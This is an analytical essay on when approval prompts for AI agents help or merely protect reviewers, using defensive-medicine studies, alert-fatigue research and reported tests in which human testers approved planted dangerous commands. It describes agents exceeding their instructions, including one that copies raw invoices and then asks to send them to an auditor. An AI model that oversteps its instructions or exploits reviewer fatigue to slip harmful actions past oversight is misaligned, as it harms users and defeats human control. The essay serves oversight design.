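An approval prompt costs the invented company about the same whether it stops a fraudulent payment or only gives a manager a signature to point to later. The company has to tell useful prompts from self-protective ones before it can decide which to drop. Health researchers have been trying to make the same distinction among medical tests since the 1970s. Their findings differ widely, partly because some studies asked doctors about their motives and others observed what doctors did when the risk of a lawsuit changed.

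### Extra tests and avoided patients

Doctors practise defensive medicine by ordering needless tests (assurance) or by avoiding risky patients and procedures (avoidance), and people who oversee AI agents can do the equivalent of either. A manager might require a second signature on every refund an agent issues, even though the second signer has never refused one. A risk assessor might turn down an agent that would sort invoices, because nobody will blame the assessor for the hours staff keep spending on that work. Assurance adds approval prompts, while avoidance keeps out agents that would have produced some, so the two can partly offset each other in a company's total number of prompts.

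### What doctors say they do

In two surveys, most doctors reported practising defensive medicine. *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings* (Abdelhamid, Gohary and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 340 doctors at an Egyptian university hospital and found that 95% reported at least one defensive practice. About 80% had ordered unnecessary tests, and a similar share had avoided high-risk patients. *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan* (Ghozlan, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that 84% of the 211 doctors surveyed reported defensive practices.

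These percentages are a poor measure of how much defensive medicine doctors practice. The Egyptian survey counted any doctor who had ever done one of six things. The Jordanian doctors' average score was only 2.1 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Both surveys relied on volunteers and on the doctors' own view of what was unnecessary.

Surveys can also count useful behaviour as defensive. *Comparison of accusations against physicians and the practice of defensive medicine* reports that about 95% of 210 doctors did more than they otherwise would to protect themselves legally. The most common practice, at 89%, was explaining procedures to patients in more detail, and 71% kept more detailed records. Patients probably benefit from both. Only 44% said they ordered extra tests.

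Defensive medicine's share of spending is far smaller than the share of doctors who practice it. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* cites a study in which 28% of doctors' orders, but only 13% of costs, were judged at least partly defensive. On those figures, the average defensive order cost about 40% as much as the average of other orders. The review article *Defensive Medicine* gives an estimate that 2.9% of inpatient costs are purely defensive and another 10.1% partly so.

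A company would see the same kind of gap if it asked its reviewers whether they had ever requested an approval to protect themselves. Even if 95% said yes, such requests could make up one in three prompts or one in three thousand. To estimate the cost, the company needs to know how many of these requests there are, what each one costs, and how many the reviewers would have made anyway.

### Patients who could not sue

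Researchers can study defensive medicine without judging doctors' motives by looking at what happens when the threat of a lawsuit falls. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied all elderly patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They found that reforms that directly reduced liability pressure on doctors cut spending on these patients by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. If that is right, at least 5% of the spending had protected doctors while doing very little for patients.

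Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, had a more complete change to study, because some patients in the US Military Health System cannot sue at all. The system insures service members and their families, and the researchers had records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Whether a patient can sue depends on who they are and where they receive treatment:

| | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
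|---|---|---|
| Active-duty service members | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family members and retirees | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients in the two kinds of hospital. Military hospitals might treat everybody more cheaply for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, so the researchers made the same comparison for family members and retirees, who can sue in either place. Any difference in these patients' treatment must come from something other than the ban on suing. Suppose that active-duty patients cost 9% less in military hospitals than in civilian ones, and that the other patients cost 4% less (invented figures). The 4% is due to the hospitals, and the remaining 5% is the estimated effect of the ban.

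The comparison could still mislead, because active-duty patients with complicated illnesses might choose civilian hospitals more often than family members do. The researchers therefore used the closure of 15 military hospitals as a natural experiment, since it forced some patients to go elsewhere whatever their illness. According to the online appendix by Frakes and Gruber, a closure made patients living nearby 23% less likely to receive inpatient care at a military hospital. Active-duty patients, some of whom could now sue, then received about 3% to 4% more intensive treatment relative to other patients. This average includes many patients who had not changed hospitals, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

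Inpatient spending was about 5% lower for patients who could not sue, and diagnostic testing was 22% lower, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Doctors' fear of lawsuits therefore mostly affected the search for a diagnosis. The researchers found no sign that patients did worse, but did not consider this conclusive. Service members are healthier than most people, and an extra test is less likely to save a healthy patient's life.

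### When liability fell and spending did not

Paik, Black and Hyman (2017) found nearly the opposite in *Damage caps and defensive medicine, revisited*, a study of nine US states that introduced damage caps between 2002 and 2005. A damage cap limits how much a court can award an injured patient, so it should make doctors less afraid of lawsuits. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report no significant change in Medicare's hospital spending and a 4% to 5% rise in the spending that physicians direct. Total Medicare spending rose by 1% to 3%, although the rise was not statistically significant in most versions of the analysis.

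They checked this result against a national database of malpractice payments from 1992 to 2012. Where fewer patients won payments from doctors, both physician-directed spending and total spending rose. They also examined the 1980s caps, which were part of the wave of reform that Kessler and McClellan had studied. With statistical controls similar to Kessler and McClellan's, they found a similar drop in spending, but it shrank to almost zero when they added more controls.

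Both findings could be right, because a cap changes much less than immunity does. Under a cap, a patient can still sue, and the doctor still has to defend the case and their reputation, so a doctor who orders scans to avoid lawsuits has almost as much reason to order them. An active-duty patient in a military hospital cannot sue the doctor at all.

How doctors are paid may also matter. Military doctors are more likely to be on a salary and so gain little from ordering another test. Many other doctors earn more when they provide more care, and fear of a lawsuit may discourage them from performing risky but profitable procedures. A cap that weakens this fear could raise spending.

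A third possibility is that caps reduce both forms of defensive medicine. Doctors order fewer needless tests, which lowers spending, but also take on patients they would have avoided, which raises it. *Medical Malpractice Reform and Defensive Medicine* found some support for this. Caps had no clear effect on spending when the analysis gave the same percentage change equal weight for every patient, but spending rose when the analysis measured changes in dollars, where a few expensive patients can dominate the result. That would happen if doctors became more willing to perform costly procedures on a minority of patients.

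More detailed evidence fits this explanation poorly. If doctors had ordered fewer needless tests and stopped avoiding risky patients after the caps of the 2000s, imaging should have fallen and heart procedures such as stenting and bypass surgery should have risen. Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black found in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* that imaging rose, while heart procedures did not increase and probably became rarer. The financial explanation accounts for the extra imaging but not for the heart procedures.

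Kessler and McClellan's estimate now deserves little weight, since it seems to depend on which controls the researcher includes. The military result is stronger and closer to a company's situation, because most people who review AI agents' actions are salaried and earn nothing extra for another check. If they resemble military doctors, a firm promise not to punish honest mistakes would reduce the number of defensive checks, but a slightly milder disciplinary policy might not.

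The company should also count the two forms of defensive behaviour separately. Suppose it makes such a promise, prompts per agent fall by 20%, and risk assessors approve 30% more agents. The total number of prompts then rises by 4%, even though both forms have declined.

### How people judge someone who overrules an AI

A reviewer's fear of blame depends on how other people will judge the decision if it goes wrong. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Participants read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose with advice from an AI. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a much larger one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to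 7.

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Non-standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with another US sample and found that the AI's support raised the rating by only 0.42 points. They also surveyed 248 German hospital doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The doctors were more lenient overall, but when the AI had recommended standard care, they too thought it less reasonable to reject its advice than to accept it.

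Jurors may judge a radiologist's mistake more harshly if the radiologist overruled an AI that was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. This fell to 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, but rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

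A reviewer who approves an agent's action has followed an AI's suggestion, which may protect them a little if the action does damage. But if an automated check had flagged the action first, the reviewer is in the position of the radiologist who dismissed a correct warning. Reviewers therefore protect themselves best by refusing everything the check flags, including the false alarms.

The invented company's figures show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the check flags exactly the riskiest 5% of actions, and these include all the harmful ones. One flagged action in 500 is then harmful, so approving one without further review causes an average of $40 in damage. If the action is worth $100, the company should want the reviewer to approve it. But if a bad approval would cost the reviewer $5,000 in lost pay and prospects, approving costs the reviewer $10 on average, while refusing costs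 nothing. Cutting the penalty to $500 reduces the average cost of approving to $1, but refusing still costs less. The company therefore also has to make needless refusals count against the reviewer, for instance by including them in the same monthly report as bad approvals.

It can also tell people how often its automated check is wrong. In the case where the AI and the radiologist both missed a brain bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did when they were told how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. At the invented company, 99.8% of flagged actions would be harmless, and anyone judging a reviewer who approved a harmful one should know that figure.

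A reviewer who approves an agent's mistake may overestimate how much others will excuse them because an agent was involved. *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019) found that people who imagined following a bad suggestion felt less responsible if it came from a machine than if it came from a human expert. But *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that observers held people slightly more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a person, although they did not punish them more.

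All these experiments used short written scenarios, and no managers judged their own staff. The medical experiments also included only cases where a patient had come to harm, so they cannot show how people judge a needless refusal.

### An extra look that changed nothing

A later experiment by some of the same radiology researchers comes close to measuring the value of a defensive check. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which gave 282 people one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. In both versions, the radiologist missed the bleeding and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist who read the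 scan once had failed in their duty, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

The extra reading helped the radiologist a lot but did not help this patient. It might help patients in other cases, because a radiologist who forms an opinion first is less likely to copy the AI's mistakes. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that an AI's error can lead radiologists to make errors they would not have made alone. The same step can therefore be useful, defensive or both, and a company cannot tell which from how a policy describes the step.

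### A test for an approval step

A company can ask whether an approval step ever changes what the agent does, whether people keep it when they have no blame to fear, and who asked for it.

The company can answer most of the first question from its log. It should count refusals and edits, then check whether they prevented any harm, since a reviewer who corrects the tone of an email has changed the action without making it safer. A short record without changes proves little, however. Under the invented company's policy of approving everything, a prompt costs $1.22 and a harmful action costs $20,000, so the prompts pay for themselves if about one in 16,400 prevents a harmful action. By the rule of three, the company would need about 49,000 reviews without a useful refusal to show that the true rate is lower. It produces that many prompts in a little over two weeks, but a team with 50 prompts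 a day would need almost three years.

A reviewer who approves every action without reading it also leaves a record with no changes. Before dropping the review step, the company should check a random sample of approved actions for harm. If it finds any, the reviewer missed it, and the review needs fixing.

To test whether people would still request approval if they couldn't be blamed for skipping it, the company can copy the military study. It chooses a kind of action that is low-risk and easy to undo, and makes approval optional for all teams. It then randomly selects half of the teams and promises them in writing that it won't discipline their members for skipping approval in good faith. If these teams request 600 approvals a month and the others request 1,000, about 400 of the 1,000 were probably requested for self-protection.

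Some of those 400 may still have been useful, because people also skip checks that are tedious, so the company should also compare the harm in the two groups. If harm rises in the teams with the promise, the fear of blame had been making people careful. The promise also has to be believable, because a team that has just seen a colleague lose a bonus over a bad approval will keep requesting approvals despite it.

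The same idea works for refused deployments. A risk assessor can record both their official decision on each proposal and the decision they would make if somebody else had to sign. If they rejected a proposal officially but would have approved it otherwise, it deserves another look, perhaps by someone with a stake in the project's success as well as its failure.

The third question is who asked for the step, and after what incident. A database owner's request to approve deletions suggests a real risk, because the owner would have to deal with the damage. A request from someone who would only have to explain the damage is more likely to be defensive. This is the weakest of the three tests, because people who fear blame are sometimes right about the danger. It also helps to know which incident led to the request, because the step may have spread from a team that needed it to several that did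 not. Similarly, among the Egyptian doctors, 44% gave a colleague's legal trouble as a reason for defensive practice, while only 26% gave their own.

When a company introduces a check, it should record who asked for it, because defensive habits can become the norm. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of neurosurgeons, found that 72% ordered scans purely for defensive reasons. According to the paper, scans for back pain are becoming a standard part of the first examination. Once they are standard, a doctor who skips the scan departs from normal practice and has more to fear from a lawsuit. A company that has required two signatures for five years will have the same difficulty going back to one.

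### Accountability when a check changes nothing

One objection to this test is that approval has a purpose even if the reviewer never refuses anything. It identifies a person responsible for the decision, whom an injured customer can complain to and investigators can question. It may also make people more careful beforehand. An engineer who knows that a colleague will read an agent's commands may give the agent clearer instructions, leaving fewer commands to refuse.

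The trial with optional approvals would show the second of these benefits if the company measures both how many harmful actions agents propose and how many of those actions reviewers stop. If agents in the teams with the promise start to propose more harmful actions, the approval step had been deterring them. In medicine, too, not everything that protects the doctor is necessarily waste. The review article *Defensive Medicine* cites a study in which doctors with average hospital costs of $39,379 had a 0.3% annual risk of a malpractice claim, compared with 1.5% for those with average costs of $19,725. The review treats this as evidence that extra tests protect doctors from claims, but some of the extra spending may also have prevented the injuries that lead to claims.

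The company can make someone responsible for an agent's actions without requiring approval for each one. It can name one person for each agent, keep a full log, and have that person review a random sample. At a minute per action and $100 an hour, reviewing 500 actions a month costs about $833. Requiring approval for everything costs the invented company $110,000. Reviewing a sample cannot stop an action in advance, so it can replace only prompts that were not stopping anything either, and only where no law requires a person to approve.

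A signature also provides little accountability if the person signing had no real chance to notice the problem. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each prompt gets through 180 an hour. If one of the approved actions deletes a customer's records, the company can name the reviewer in its incident report, but that doesn't help the customer, and it gives the reviewer a good reason to refuse more requests.

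## Measuring how repeated approvals wear down reviewers

The condition for a worthwhile check, *c* < *p* × *h* × *L*, treats the reviewer's catch rate *h* as fixed. But someone who sees more prompts may read each one less carefully, so an added check can weaken the others. Suppose reviewers see *n* prompts a month, *m* of them for harmful actions, and catch a share *h*(*n*) of those. One more prompt, for an action that is harmful with probability *p*, changes the expected number of harmful actions they stop by

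$$p\,h(n+1) - m\,[h(n)-h(n+1)]$$

A new prompt does more harm than good if the attention it takes from reviewers lets through more harm than the prompt stops. Suppose reviewers see eight harmful actions a month and catch half of them. The company then adds 1,000 prompts a month for routine actions, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. The new prompts stop one harmful action every 20 months. That gain disappears if the catch rate falls from 50% to 49.4%, a drop nobody would notice without measuring it.

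### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic published a large test of reviewers' attention in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

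The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the automated check alone.

The testers also got worse as they went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate did not change with the length of the session.

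This decline looks like approval fatigue, but it explains few of the misses. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have missed 874. Most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts before it. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts in their ordinary work, or may not have understood what they were approving. Shorter sessions would not have helped much in either case.

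### How far to trust the result

The catch rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers did not know the code and had nothing to lose if the command destroyed it. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them, and the testers saw one dangerous command per session, far more than most reviewers see.

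The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the average. Anthropic does not say how many testers each rate is based on, or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random time. If the timing was not random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and some of the decline could come from comparing different people.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. The 89% catch rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false alarm rate from a separate test, where the automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for the company's staff. The check also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly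 be from 9% to 30%, but even 30% would be far better than the testers managed. However, the post calls the check "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action before approving it.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for single actions in Claude Code as a sign that many users click through without reading. They might be, but the rate alone can't show it. If *p* is the base rate, *H* the catch rate and *F* the share of harmless actions that reviewers refuse, then

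$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - pH - (1-p)F$$

If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of prompts, 0.01 percentage points less than a reviewer who approves everything. Anthropic's users approve a smaller share of prompts than the perfect reviewer would.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they are willing to disagree with an agent when they can see what it plans to do and have an opinion about it. But users often reject a plan just because they want to change it, so the gap between 3% and 39% does not measure how many dangerous commands they miss.

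A rising approval rate is also ambiguous. Anthropic's earlier post put the rate at 93%, and since then the agents may have improved or the users may have become more careless. Yu and colleagues faced this problem when they studied people who review agents' code. Between the first and last tenth of these people's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' later submissions were not smaller, either.

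Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than earned trust, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. But reviewers have to explain requests for changes and don't have to explain approvals, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if people read just as carefully. To settle the question, the researchers would have needed to measure whether the code got better, and they had no such measure.

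Software that learns from past approvals can make the problem worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that such software not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may have approved out of fatigue or under time pressure.

### Testing attention directly

The most reliable measure is a planted test, because the company knows the right answer. It occasionally replaces the text of a prompt with a harmful action and makes sure that approving it does nothing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed tests to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training.

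Breast screening shows how to measure this and how a test can mislead. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer did not become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans as one set, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in the later session. Rarity therefore lowers the catch rate even among experts, and a test session full of harmful actions will make reviewers look better than they are in routine work.

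Frequent tests also change people's behaviour. In a simulated screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding fake targets made participants find more real ones, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Participants had become more willing to report a target, but no better at telling targets from non-targets. A company that plants tests should therefore also track how often reviewers refuse harmless actions.

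To measure fatigue, the invented company should place each test at a random point in a session, then compare catch rates by position. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as Anthropic's, from 17% to 5%, it needs about 210 tests, half early in sessions and half late. If the company requires approval for everything and spreads the tests over three months, about one prompt in 1,300 is a test. Even then, the tests outnumber the real harmful actions by about eight to one, so reviewers probably catch a smaller share of the real ones than of the tests.

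Some reviewers will show no decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* followed 360 experts who read scans from more than a million women. Their detection rate did not change measurably over the first 200 cases after a break, and they got faster. The 95% confidence interval allows for a fall of about a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer over those cases, while the odds that Anthropic's testers would stop a dangerous command fell by about three-quarters. The experts had trained for the task, and reading scans was their job rather than an interruption to it.

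Those experts also show why a shorter reading time is weak evidence of fatigue, since people speed up as they get better at a task. Reading time is more useful for ruling out attention than for proving it, because a reviewer who approves a ten-line command in one second has not read it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people take longer over more complex actions, as they should if they are reading. But managers may start to use the data to judge staff, who then learn to leave a prompt open for ten seconds before they approve it.

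### What happened when hospitals changed the number of alerts

Hospitals have studied alert fatigue since before anyone used AI agents. Their alerts are warnings, so a doctor who ignores one is like a reviewer who approves an agent's action.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points.

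But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over the following months. Clinicians seem to have been affected more by how many alerts arrived at once and how many were redundant than by the total they had ever seen. If reviewers of AI agents are similar, removing duplicate prompts should help more than spreading the same prompts across more people. The study was observational, however. Patients with complicated illnesses set off more reminders, and their doctors may have had good reasons to ignore some of them.

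A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units provides stronger evidence. The units switched to a system that alerted doctors only to high-risk drug combinations. Doctors then gave 12% fewer of those combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. The review article *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* adds that the trial included 9,887 patients and doctors properly monitored more of the remaining combinations. Only five of the units had used such alerts before, so some of the improvement may have come from introducing alerts in the other four.

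The same review reports that doctors in intensive care override about 90% of these alerts and that 84% of those overrides seem appropriate.

### A model in which safety peaks below full review

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out what would follow if reviewers tired in a particular way. An automated guard scores each action for risk, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. After ℓ reviews, the person catches a dangerous action with probability

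$$r(\ell) = \max\big(r_{\min},\; 1 - s \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

Here *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring, *s* is the loss of reliability with each further review, and *r*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest reliability can fall. Turan sets *s* at 0.02 and *r*ₘᵢₙ at 0.2. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches everything for 25 reviews, then the catch rate falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

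Turan simulated this reviewer on 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking.

| Reviews before tiring | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions missed at that setting | Dangerous actions missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says he assumed the fatigue curve. No people took part in the simulation, so it can show what would happen if reviewers tired this way but not whether they do.

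The result also depends on the guard recognising some harmless actions, which would otherwise use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrived. In the model, each review tires the reviewer only for later ones, and even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of the dangerous actions they review. If the guard picked actions at random, each extra review would therefore still raise the expected number of dangerous actions caught, and reviewing everything would be safest. Fatigue alone doesn't justify cutting prompts if a company can't tell which ones to cut.

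Neither 64% nor 72% is a suitable target. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 at the invented company. The company has far more harmless actions to skip, so the best share to review is probably much lower. Turan's reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers after a break, while Anthropic's testers caught only 17% at the start.

### Better prompts rather than fewer

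Mitchell and colleagues instead think the same evidence shows that companies give reviewers too little support, rather than too much to review. Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, and letting the agent finish a logical unit of work so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. Passi and Singh similarly argue that a chance to intervene is useless unless the reviewer also knows what the agent can do, sees what it is doing and can change its course. An approval prompt often provides little of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 that involved uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run every command in the script.

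*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a better prompt helps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

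The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
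| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers with the fuller prompts refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, but they also became better at telling them apart. Their *d′*, which measures that ability, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the organised version. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts, and the extra benefit of organising them could be due to chance.

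This is good evidence for the design view and against a simple version of the fatigue argument. Volunteers in the short description group approved more than half of the harmful requests in a session of only 12 decisions, which can hardly have worn them out.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives another reason not to expect much from cutting prompts alone. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Another group saw only ten prompts, including all seven unrequested actions, and blocked 53.9% of them, so having fewer harmless prompts to read did not make people more careful. Some of the unrequested actions were mild, such as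 calling the airport to confirm a flight, so approving them was not always a mistake. The study also probably had too few prompts to tire anyone.

The disagreement matters less once a company counts the cost of better prompts. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about 17 seconds longer with the organised version than with the short description. At $100 an hour, that would add about $42,000 a month to the invented company's 90,000 prompts under full approval, but only $2,300 to the 4,900 prompts under the selective policy. A company can support its reviewers properly much more easily if they have fewer prompts to review.

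### Paying people to watch a reliable system

A well-designed approval prompt doesn't help if the reviewer won't read it. The economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, a reviewer who approves everything without reading gets nearly the same results as one who reads carefully, so pay based on results barely rewards the extra effort.

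Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, derive how fast the cost rises. Suppose a company pays a reviewer *R* for each action that turns out well. Careful reading costs the reviewer effort worth *k* and raises the chance of catching a harmful action by *q*. The reviewer gains from reading only if

$$R \times p \times q > k, \quad\text{or}\quad R > \frac{k}{p\,q}$$

The required payment grows in proportion to 1/*p*. If *k* is 50 cents, *q* is 0.5 and one action in 10,000 is harmful, the company would have to pay $10,000 for every action that turned out well. If the agent became ten times safer, the payment would rise to $100,000. Yin and colleagues prove that the cost of more elaborate accuracy-based bonuses also grows without limit as errors disappear, though more slowly. Fining reviewers for misses would spare the company from paying for all the harmless actions,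 but it would encourage the defensive refusals described in the previous section.

Their solution is to pay reviewers for catching planted tests. If one prompt in 100 is a test, the reviewer needs a bonus of only $100 for each one caught, however reliable the agent is. A reviewer who catches half of the tests then costs the company an average of 50 cents per prompt. A company could afford that for a few thousand prompts a month, but at 90,000 prompts a month the bonuses would add $45,000. The bonus should also depend on approving harmless actions, or reviewers will earn it by refusing anything unusual.

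Bastani and Cachon's model assumes that people care only about pay and effort, not professional pride or customers. But they do explain why telling reviewers to pay attention may not work for long. Knowledge at Wharton reports that companies may respond by delaying adoption, accepting occasional failures or even preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so people know where to look.

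### The invented company's catch rates

When the invented company's reviewers must approve every action, they catch 14% of the harmful ones, about the same share as Anthropic's testers. Under the selective policy, they review only the riskiest 5% of actions, which include 80% of the harmful ones. They catch half of the harmful actions they see, or 40% of the total.

The least certain assumption is that reviewers catch half of harmful actions. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught between 45% and 76% of harmful requests, depending on the prompt, and Yan's participants caught about 60% when every action needed their approval. Both groups had short sessions in which harmful actions were common, so 50% may be too high for reviewers who see one harmful action in about 600 prompts.

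If reviewers under the selective policy caught only 17% of the harmful actions they saw, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, the policy's catch rate would fall to 13.6%. That is almost the same as the rate from requiring approval for every action, though the selective policy would use only about a twentieth of the prompts. Requiring approval for every action would offer better protection than the assumed 40% only if reviewers kept their catch rate above 40% through all 90,000 prompts.

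## Measuring the move to unmonitored tools

Strict oversight can reduce the harm agents do in a company's approved tools but increase total harm if it pushes enough work into unmonitored tools. Air safety regulators in the United States faced the same problem when they considered a rule to protect infants.

### Infant seats on aircraft

Children under two can fly free in the United States if they sit on a parent's lap. In the early 2000s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to require them to sit in child-restraint seats, which would usually have meant buying another ticket. Some families would have driven instead, and driving is far more dangerous than flying. Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, worked out how many families could switch to driving before the rule caused more deaths than it prevented.

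Children under two boarded about 6.5 million flights a year. For passengers of all ages, there were 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings, and 30% of deaths happened in crashes that somebody survived, where a restraint might help. In those crashes, the researchers assumed, a restrained infant had half the average passenger's risk of dying, and an unrestrained infant had 2.5 times the risk of a restrained one. The number of deaths that the rule would prevent each year is then

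$$6{,}500{,}000 \times \frac{27.7}{100{,}000{,}000} \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times (2.5 - 1) \approx 0.4$$

Under the same study's assumptions about driving, if all these families drove, about 13 people a year would die on the road and between five and six fewer would die in the air, a net increase of about 7.5 deaths. The rule would therefore cause as many deaths as it prevents if 5.4% of the families switched to driving. This break-even share rises to about 13% if the drive that replaces each flight is 200 miles instead of 300, and falls to about 1% if these parents have as many fatal crashes per mile as the average motorist. Newman and colleagues concluded that the true figure was probably 5% to 10%.

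They did not try to estimate how many families would drive. The FAA had put the share at about 20% in 1995, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which wanted the rule, thought that was too high. A break-even figure makes such a dispute easier to settle, because the two sides only have to agree on whether the true number is above or below it.

The FAA dropped the plan in 2005, according to the Associated Press' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005). The safety board's acting chairman objected that crews put away coffee pots for takeoff but leave infants unrestrained. Parents can still hold infants on their laps, which Kaufman (2026) approves of in *Allow Carriers on Planes*.

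The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) assumed that 14% of families would drive and calculated that the rule would cause 72 extra deaths in ten years and save at most one infant. It noted that nobody had firmly established how many travellers switch to driving when fares rise. But flying had become so safe that the exact share hardly mattered. At the same death rates, the rule would do more harm than good even if only 0.2% of families switched.

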